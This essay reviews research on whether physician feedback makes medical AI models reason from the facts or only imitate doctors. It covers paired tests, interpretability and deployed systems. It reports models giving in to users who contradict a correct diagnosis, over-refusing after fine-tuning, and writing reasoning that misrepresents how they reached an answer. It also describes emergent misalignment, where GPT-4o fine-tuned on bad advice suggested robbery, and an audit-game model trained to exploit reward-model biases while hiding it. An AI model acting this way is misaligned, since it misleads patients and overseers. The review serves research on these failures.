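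*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found a similar gap between choosing an answer and writing one on the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. When GPT-4.1 could look up relevant texts, it scored up to 88.4% on the multiple-choice part. But examiners found serious errors of legal logic and procedure in the models' answers to the practical written part. The two parts set different tasks, so this was not a paired test.

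None of these exam studies changed a fact about the patient. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) comes closer. It used questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that require both the text and a medical image. The researchers replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. A model that relied on the image would switch to that option, but accuracy fell sharply.

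The same study found that presentation affected accuracy when it should not have. With the images removed, shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.0, but hardly changed GPT-4o's.

### Patients who write differently

Patients don't write like exam authors, so other researchers have kept the medical facts and changed how a message is written. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite patients' messages by swapping or removing the patient's gender, adding hedging words, or adding exclamations and words such as "really". Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

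The researchers conclude that the students' decisions were steadier than the models'. They measured this with *mutual information*, which is how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. It is low when answers change at random, but also when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. The models almost never recommended managing at home, so their lower scores may partly reflect uniform answers.

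Suppose a student recommends home care to 40 of 100 patients for each version of the messages, but changes the advice for ten patients between versions. The mutual information is about 0.51 bits. A model that recommends home care to the same two patients both times never changes its advice, but its mutual information is only 0.14 bits. The student would therefore score as steadier than the model, and this effect could explain some of the reported gap.

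The follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a better measure and more experienced experts. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience judged the cases. Three of them read each original message, and their majority vote set the correct answer. The researchers then measured how far accuracy fell when the message changed. On the original messages, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. When the message became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

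Because a rewrite might accidentally change the medical content of a case, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Decision | Physicians | MedGemma-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
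| Manage at home | +0.5 | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.2 | −6.9 | −0.7 |
| Visit | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.5 | −6.0 | −16.3 | −12.5 |
| Test or referral | +1.4 | +0.1 | −3.4 | −2.6 | −15.6 | −19.5 |
| Overall | +0.8 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −3.6 | −13.0 | −14.2 |

The physicians' judgments were stable partly because the researchers kept only cases on which the physicians had not changed their minds. The researchers should have used one panel to choose the cases and another for the comparison. The drops for Qwen and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss for this reason, but those for the other three models are small enough that a separate panel of physicians might have shown a similar drop. All five models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026.

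Both studies found that models recommend more care than people do, including care that the physicians considered unnecessary. An approval-imitating policy would do this if it had learned in training that "see a doctor" is rarely marked wrong, but so would a policy whose developer had deliberately made it cautious.

### False premises and contradictions

A user can also build a mistake into the question. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so a truthful answer has to reject the premise. The researchers wrote 50 such requests about drugs whose brand and generic names the models had matched almost perfectly in an earlier test.

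GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B refused the most, but fewer than half. When the prompt allowed the models to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 and gave the correct reason. They had learned the names in pretraining but did not use that knowledge until prompted to.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 300 examples of well-founded refusals. On new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 in 100 to 100 in 100, and 79 of them gave the correct reason. The refusals also extended to requests with false premises about singers, writers and places.

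A paired test also includes a sensible request, which the model should answer. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 sensible requests, and the fine-tuned Llama3-8B with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance, since the models explained their refusals. But these refusals suggest that some of the improvement came from refusing more often in general. An approval-imitating policy trained on refusals would show the same pattern, although 20 requests are too few to measure the pattern well.

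Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested more recent models in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. In one test, the patient's account contradicts the objective findings. For example, a patient denies drinking, but blood tests point to liver damage from alcohol. The researchers counted how often a model reversed its verdict after judging the consistent version correctly. GPT-5 did so in 27% of cases, Qwen3-Max in 15%, Gemini 3 Pro in 10% and DeepSeek in 6%.

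Shen and colleagues suggest that RLHF made GPT-5 too agreeable. That is a guess, because they did not compare versions of GPT-5 with and without RLHF. The test had only 40 cases, all written by clinicians at one hospital, and GPT-5's rate is based on nine reversals.

Qwen3-8B reversed 9 of its 33 correct verdicts before supervised fine-tuning on medical texts and 14 of 28 afterwards. Its judgments also became less consistent when only the patient's gender, age or place of residence changed, with biased pairs rising from 6 to 13 in 40. The training used no reward from experts. With so few cases, a difference in reversals this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, by a rough calculation. If the difference holds up, a model can learn more medical language and still become easier to talk out of a correct diagnosis.

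The same study also shows why stability is not enough. A compressed version of a Qwen3 model reversed only 5% of its correct verdicts on the contradictory cases, fewer than any of the four large models. But it was poor at picking out the relevant facts from a long, cluttered patient story. It scored 1.06 on a measure of complete, accurate and concise extraction, compared with 4.98 for GPT-5. Shen and colleagues conclude that the compressed model was stable because it hardly detected the changes. A test that varies only the presentation would give such a model a high score. Changing a decisive fact as well would reveal the weakness.

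### Questioning by specialists

Sociologists have studied a similar problem in people. Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term *interactional expertise* for fluency in a specialism's language without the ability to practise it. They test for it with an imitation game, in which a judge puts open-ended questions to a practitioner and to someone who has learned only the language, then tries to work out which is which.

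In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins said judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. He attributed this to colour-blind people's lifelong immersion in the language of people who see colour. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that people immersed in a specialist group's language did as well in conversation as its practising members. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, Collins got the idea after spending so long with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves that he could more or less pass as one.

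Despite these results, questioning may still be able to separate a grounded policy from one that has only learned how doctors talk, because interactional expertise is more than a stock of approved phrases. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes interactional experts as people who have absorbed the tacit parts of a specialism but cannot reliably practise it. A colour-blind person can't see whether a strawberry is ripe but can say that it isn't if told that it is still green. A chatbot also gets its facts in words, so it could be grounded in the sense used here without having examined a patient, as long as its advice changes with the facts it is told.

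An ordinary imitation game does not measure this directly, because the judge may spot the chatbot by its politeness or neat lists even when its medical advice is sound. A specialist can make the game more useful by changing the case in follow-up questions, such as "What if it only hurt when they chewed?" or "What if they were 24?" The conversation becomes a series of paired tests. Because the specialist can choose each change in response to the last answer, it is harder for a policy to pass with shortcuts than on a fixed list of cases. The judge should record whether the advice was right separately from whether it sounded like a doctor's.

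### Correct definitions and failed applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a test that works for people can fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a haiku correctly can usually recognise one too, so a teacher needs only a few questions.

The researchers call such a set of questions a *keystone*. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, meaning the rule that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might hold. A keystone $S$ is a smallest set of questions for which

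$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow \ f = f^*$$

Anyone whose interpretation $f$ gives the right answer to every question $x$ in the keystone must therefore have the right concept. This guarantee covers only $\mathcal{F}_h$, the interpretations that people hold. A model's interpretation might fall outside that set and be correct on the keystone but wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

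Physicians' rubrics may depend on the same assumption. If a junior doctor explains that jaw pain with sweating can come from the heart, a senior colleague can reasonably expect them to recognise the next such patient. A criterion that requires this explanation is therefore a reasonable test of the junior doctor's understanding. A policy may meet the criterion by giving the explanation and still miss a heart problem when the pain is between the shoulder blades.

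Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong about whether an example was valid about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the errors on that task so that guessing scores 1.

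The researchers also asked each model whether the examples it had just written were valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2%. (The published scores are again double these rates.) Because this inconsistency varies so much between models, the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current models.

The main weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure a human baseline by having people take the whole test. They give examples of errors that they believe nobody who understood the concept would make, but an economics student who can define a dominant strategy may still misread a table of payoffs.

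*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects more broadly to arguments of this type. A gap between human and model performance proves that a model lacks a capability only if the capability is all or nothing, and people have such capabilities in degrees. On this view, a model that defines a concept and applies it correctly 60% of the time partly understands it. Its errors could still harm patients, but a single failed pair cannot show that a policy has learned only to imitate.

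### Comparing the policy with experts and with its earlier self

Experts also respond to how a case is presented. In part of their 2025 study, Gourabathina and colleagues turned written cases into simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and then into summaries of what the patient said. Medical students recommended home care over 30% more often after reading the summaries than the original cases, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out something important, in which case the students were right to change their advice. Without the students for comparison, the models' consistency would have seemed entirely good.

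A fair human baseline is hard to get because a physician who sees both versions of a case will notice what changed. Researchers therefore usually give the two versions to different physicians, but ordinary disagreement between physicians then looks like sensitivity to the wording. In the 2026 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, the physicians scored 90.5% on the original messages. If each physician's answers also counted towards the majority that set the correct answer, about 28.5% of decisions were split two to one, and two physicians reading the same message would have disagreed about 19% of the time. Researchers avoid this problem with a model by giving it both versions and comparing its answers.

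Researchers could correct for this by having more physicians read the original message and subtracting the rate at which they disagree. They could also show the same physician the second version months later, although experts do not always judge the same case the same way twice.

A policy that does as well as physicians on paired tests may have gained that ability in pretraining, before any expert judged its answers. It may also have seen the questions before. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options, the best ones reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden exam questions. The models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. Easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct, which could explain the gap, but new cases are still safer for testing.

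To find out what expert feedback adds, researchers would have to give the four versions of each case to the starting model, a policy trained on physicians' labels and a policy trained on lay raters' labels. The cases should also differ from any pairs used in training, since Fan and Yoon's method already trains policies on questions that differ in one important fact. Suppose the starting model recommends an ambulance in 80% of answers when the user has been carrying boxes and is sweating, and in 30% when a dentist has just taken out a tooth. If training on physicians' labels raises these rates to 95% and 45%, the policy will do better on a test made up only of heart attacks. But the difference between the two rates is still 50 points, so the training has only made the policy more willing to recommend an ambulance.

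## Evidence from inside reward models and policies

If a policy recommends an ambulance in every heart-attack version of the jaw-pain case and a painkiller in every dental version, it may be weighing the symptoms or responding to some cue that happens to separate the cases the testers wrote. Behavioural tests can rule out only the cues that someone thought to vary. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

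### Recovering what raters rewarded

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, which are hard to read directly because one number rarely stands for one idea. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list as a sum of patterns, called *features*, from a fixed set. It is "sparse" because only a few features are active in any one text. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. For example, one feature might track emojis and another talk of heart disease.

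Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, used this method on seven collections of preferences. They converted both answers in a pair to lists of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. The autoencoder then described each difference with about four active features out of 32, and a language model wrote a label for each feature. The last step estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

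$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b_j z_j + g\,\ell)}}$$

$z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. The numbers $a$, $b_j$ and $g$ come from fitting the formula to the choices. A positive $b_j$ means that raters tended to choose the answer with more of feature $j$, after allowing for length.

The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

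| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early RLHF data | Gives advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic's early RLHF data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
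| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The first row conflicts with what HealthBench's physicians ask for, which includes seeking missing context. This doesn't show that medical training would have changed the raters' preferences, because most of the raters' conversations were not about medicine and a clarifying question is often unnecessary.

These features correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them. In one collection, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability seemed irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could still penalize the topic where it is relevant. Similarly, a reward model trained on doctors' choices could penalize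 advice to call an ambulance in an emergency if most of its training questions were about minor complaints.

Changing a small number of labels can have a large effect on a reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal, and a reward model trained on their votes chose the safe answer 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. A developer with little money for experts could use the method to find the kinds of pairs where expert labels would matter most.

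The method examines preference data rather than the reward model itself. Its features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so the reward model also used information that the features missed. Other researchers have looked inside reward models. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* searched a 7-billion-parameter model for the features that most raised or lowered its score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) built an autoencoder into the reward model and found one feature for structured, analytical text and another for ethical considerations. Both tended to be active in answers people preferred. Such labels identify a feature's topic but don't show whether the text is correct. A reward model with a feature for heart disease could still reward talk of heart disease in an answer to the dental patient.

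### Comparing two groups of judges on the same answers

None of the seven collections has both expert and crowdworker labels for the same answers. A difference between two collections could therefore come from the judges, the questions, or the models that answered them.

The method would suit such a comparison well, because the autoencoder learns its features from the answers alone. Researchers could train one autoencoder on the 7,034 medical pairs that physicians relabelled for Lyu and colleagues, then fit the formula once to the users' choices and once to the physicians'. Any difference in the fitted numbers would come from the difference between the two groups of judges.

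It could also distinguish noise from bias. If each judge's score is a weighted sum of the features, random mistakes shrink all the weights by the same factor, while a bias changes their proportions. The weights below are invented.

| Feature of the answer | Physicians | Users who only make more mistakes | Users who want reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency care | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Asks about missing details | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
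| Reassures the user | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The method would need changes before it could detect medical judgment, though. Movva and colleagues gave it only the answers, because adding the user's question did not improve its predictions on their data. But a grounded judge rewards ambulance advice for some questions and penalizes it for others. Without the questions, the method cannot distinguish that judge from one who likes ambulance advice in general. A set of 32 broad features may also miss small differences that matter to a doctor, such as 500 milligrams of a drug instead of 5,000.

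### A traced diagnosis

The same kind of analysis can trace how a policy gets from the facts of a case to its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a stand-in that approximates the model's internal computation with 30 million features, and used it to map which features activate which others as the model produces a particular word.

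In the main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model output "visual disturbances", a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but the model's features for it became active. Features for pregnancy activated them most strongly, followed by features for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the disease, including the one the model named. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, which can also cause pain in that place, were also active.

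The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the real model. The features for the disease's other signs switched off, and the most likely answer changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders. The model's answer therefore depended on an internal representation of the diagnosis, as one would expect of a grounded policy.

Lindsey and colleagues call the case simple, with textbook symptoms and an obvious candidate diagnosis. Their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes. Some of the published cases were still less clear-cut. In one, about a woman who developed a severe headache at the gym, features for a brain haemorrhage led to a question about neck stiffness, but features for meningitis, an unlikely diagnosis, were also active.

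Researchers also can't tell from the trace whether this reasoning came from pretraining or from human feedback. As with paired tests, they would have to compare the starting model with one copy trained on physicians' labels and another trained on lay raters' labels. In the jaw-pain case, they could suppress the features for heart disease in each copy. If only one copy stopped recommending an ambulance, the other would be relying on something else, possibly other heart-related features the researchers had missed.

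### Working back from a policy to its reward

A more ambitious approach is to rebuild the reward from the finished policy. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two very small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained both to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To rebuild that reward, they paired answers from the trained model with toxic answers from the original model. They then fitted a scoring layer on top of the original model's internal representations to score the trained model's answer higher in each pair.

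The rebuilt rewards correctly distinguished toxic sentences from harmless ones 84.2% of the time for the smaller model and 88.5% of the time for the larger one. Training the smaller model with its rebuilt reward also reduced its share of toxic outputs on one test from 5.6% to about 4.1%, compared with 4.2% for the original reward.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels of toxicity, not with the original reward, and the larger model's rebuilt reward scored slightly higher than the original. It is also unclear how much of the rebuilt reward came from the trained models' behaviour. The main experiment drew its training pairs from a pool of 1,500 sentences, the same number as in the training portion of the labelled public dataset. If the pool was that training portion, the method may have learned toxicity largely from the dataset.

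The rebuilt reward was not unique either, as the theory of partial identifiability would predict. Eight versions from different points in training classified the sentences about equally well, but some gave toxic text very low scores while others mainly gave harmless text high scores. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this useful because each version is a possible account of what people want, but it is a problem for an investigator who wants to know whether doctors or crowdworkers supplied the reward.

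The investigator would also need some idea of what to look for, and outputs from before and after training, which developers of commercial models seldom provide. Here the researchers knew that the reward concerned toxicity and chose their examples to match. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study, instead trained small models called probes to estimate the feedback signal from a fine-tuned model's internal numbers, and compared the estimates with the true feedback. This comparison also requires knowing the true feedback.

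Researchers at Anthropic set a harder task, in which four teams examined a model without being told what it had been trained to do. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes that model as trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it did so. Sheshadri and colleagues released a model of the same kind so that others could test their own methods on it.

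An audit of this kind could test whether the source of feedback can be found in a trained model. Researchers would give auditors pairs of policies, each with one policy trained on physicians' labels and one on users' labels, and ask which was which. With eight pairs from separate training runs, an auditor who guessed would get at least seven right only 3.5% of the time (9 chances in 256). Comparing auditors who see only the policies' answers with auditors who can also examine their internals would show how much the internal evidence adds. Differences between judges might be harder to find than a planted objective, because nobody designed them to be large or consistent.

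### Bad medical advice and the kind of speaker

Feedback on medical answers might also change a model outside medicine. The clearest evidence comes from training on bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the answers.

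The copies trained on incorrect answers gave malicious or illegal advice on unrelated questions. One trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Copies trained on correct answers did not show it. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, and in health, making 25% of the answers subtly wrong was enough to cause it.

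To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and artificially changed each one to test its effect. The feature with the strongest effect was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Raising it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them.

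The feature's activity also gave an earlier warning than the test of behaviour. It had clearly risen when only 5% of the health answers were wrong, while the test still found no misalignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. Later studies support parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the persona before any misaligned model existed, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already has. But Betley, Warncke and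 colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, write that many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved.

The spread outside medicine may be smaller than it looks. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), fine-tuning on reckless medical advice caused misalignment in all 12 models tested, while fine-tuning on insecure code did so in only 28% of runs. The paper attributes the difference to overlap between the medical advice and the test, which also asks about safety and harm.

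These experiments are only indirect evidence about crowdworkers, because none of them trained a model on lay raters' honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, so a single number per answer can be enough to cause it. But that grader rewarded answers because they were wrong, whereas a crowdworker who prefers the ibuprofen answer rewards it for being a kind, full answer. Most of the answers that crowdworkers prefer are also not harmful.

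### Whether good advice does the converse

If training on bad advice can strengthen a reckless character in a model, expert feedback might strengthen a careful one. This would help outside medicine, and perhaps within it too. A policy that had learned the habits of a careful doctor might check for a heart problem when a patient has pain between the shoulder blades, even if every training case involved jaw pain.

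Some evidence suggests that the effects of good training can spread in this way. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. It still wrote insecure code more often than a copy repaired with secure code, so the health advice mainly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. GPT-4o wrote the advice, so no expert was involved.

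*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tested whether rewarding a model for beneficial traits helps it resist later harmful training, rather than whether it can repair the damage afterward. The researchers fine-tuned both the rewarded model and the version from before that training to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores then fell on three broader tests.

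| Test | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with the developer's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model still got worse at health questions, but the damage spread less. However, the comparison model had not had this stage of training. A third model with the same amount of reinforcement learning for a neutral goal would show whether the beneficial traits made the difference.

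The other results are mixed. In *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a preliminary project from a Harvard course, training on well-aligned answers about bioethics improved answers about environmental policy. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining designed to improve alignment did not make models meaningfully more resistant to later fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

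None of these experiments compared experts' judgments with lay raters' judgments, so they don't show that good expert feedback produces a better kind of speaker. Expert feedback could also strengthen an unwanted character, such as a doctor who worries about liability and sends every patient to hospital. Researchers could look for either effect by asking a policy trained on physicians' labels about law or money. The policy would have learned more than medical answers if its habits had changed on those questions too, and a policy trained on users' labels didn't show the same change.

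### What a model writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, which is much easier to read than their internal numbers. But Lindsey and colleagues note that this written reasoning often misrepresents the process that produced the answer.

Another of their medical cases shows the difficulty. A 45-year-old man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposes asking about chest pain. Its written explanation is that chest pain could signal an acute, life-threatening heart problem and would change how urgently he needs care. A doctor would probably approve of this answer. Inside the model, features for a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply contributed to the answer, but they received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses, or whether the danger had influenced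 its answer at all.

Training on rubrics could widen this gap. In the invented rubric for the jaw-pain question, an answer earns 0.7 points for explaining that the symptoms can come from the heart. The grader awards those points whether or not the explanation influenced the advice.

Written reasoning is more useful when it reveals something that training did not encourage the model to write. After Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect advice, its reasoning mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy", much more often than that of models rewarded for correct advice. These remarks justified further investigation and agreed with what the researchers found inside GPT-4o. Their absence would have been much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

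When the reasoning comes before the answer, researchers can test whether the answer depends on it. They could change "the sweating suggests a heart problem" to "the sweating is probably from the exertion" and let the model continue from there. If the model recommends an ambulance just as often, the original sentence was probably not the reason for its advice.

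## Evidence from deployed systems and studies with patients

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial model's internals or compare copies from different stages of its training, so they have to rely on what developers publish and on studies of people who use the finished systems.

In both kinds of evidence, experts may help train a model, write its test, or grade its answers. A good result is more convincing if different people did each job.

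### Clinicians and conversations about distress

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company had help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners in its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 clinicians. Each did one or more jobs, such as writing ideal answers, rating the safety of models' answers or giving general advice.

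OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which outside experts reviewed. It used these guides to train the model and to measure the results. It does not say whether it also trained the model on the clinicians' ideal answers or ratings.

The table shows three measures of the change. For the first, clinicians rated answers from the new model and from GPT-4o, an older model. The other two compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August.

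| Type of conversation | Undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Non-compliant answers, automated test | Non-compliant answers, estimate from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer than GPT-4o | 73% before, 8% after | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer than GPT-4o | 23% before, 9% after | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer than GPT-4o | 50% before, 3% after | 80% fewer |

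On emotional reliance, the automated test implies a 94% fall in non-compliant answers, more than twice the improvement that clinicians found. The model may have learned OpenAI's written guides better than it learned the clinicians' judgment. But the two measures compare against different earlier models and possibly use different conversations, so the gap could have other causes. Clinicians' ratings of the August version would have made the comparison much easier to interpret.

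OpenAI calls the clinicians who graded the answers independent. They were independent of the company's staff, but they belonged to the same network that had advised on the model and helped produce OpenAI's internal mental-health tests, so it is unclear whether they were independent of the training.

### Physicians and ChatGPT's health answers

OpenAI's health features involve the same physician network. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, January 2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on models' answers over 600,000 times. It says the physicians' approach is built directly into the model, which OpenAI evaluates with HealthBench. Medical Economics (2026) adds that the physicians' scores helped train the model and that the network helped design HealthBench. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer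 health*, OpenAI executives also said the network helped "train and evaluate" the health features.

By June the count had passed 700,000 answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that researchers turn the physicians' feedback into rubrics for measuring answers, but it does not specify which judgments went into training.

It also describes a study in which physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, the panel rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above those from both the physicians and older models.

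The panel was separate from the physicians who wrote the answers, but OpenAI does not say whether it was also separate from the physicians whose feedback shaped the model. The panel looked for failures such as ignoring local healthcare, missing warning signs or not asking for missing details. HealthBench's rubrics reward avoiding many of the same failures, so training towards such rubrics could have given the model an advantage over doctors who had never seen them. Avoiding these failures is still useful, so the model's answers may well have been better, but the result can't show that the model judges cases the way the physicians do.

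### Several changes at once

Even with independent graders, comparing two released models would not isolate the experts' contribution. The newer model may be built on a better base model and trained on different data. Developers also change the safety filters and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

OpenAI made several such changes around the October update. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. Its estimate of 65% fewer bad answers about suicide and self-harm covers both the new safeguards and the new model.

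Routing sensitive conversations to a more careful model can greatly reduce bad answers without changing any model. Suppose one model gives bad answers in 10% of these conversations and a more careful one in 3%. If the developer moves 80% of the conversations from the first model to the second, the overall rate falls from 10% to 4.4%, a reduction of 56%.

Rare events also make estimates from real use less certain. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of those messages but wrongly flags one in 1,000 others would flag about 1,090 messages in a million, and only 90 of them would show these possible signs. A change in the detector, or in the content of the roughly 1,000 wrongly flagged messages, could change the measured rate of bad answers.

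OpenAI reports that, in real use, possible factual errors in its health answers fell by 71% in two months. It attributes its progress to both better models and physicians' work, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

Comparing developers doesn't solve the problem. According to a summary by the software company Vellum, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and its GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% on HealthBench Professional after correction for length, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6%. Claude Fable 5 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test. Claude Fable 5.1's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic used less medical feedback, because much else may have changed between the two Claude models.

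### Good advice that people did not use

Expert graders also judge only the answer, but the user still has to understand it and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants imagined themselves in one of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain it, and chose a course of action from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

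Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. When researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition.

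Part of the loss happened during the conversation. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, less often than when the models were given the whole scenario. Participants then often left the condition out of their final answers. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

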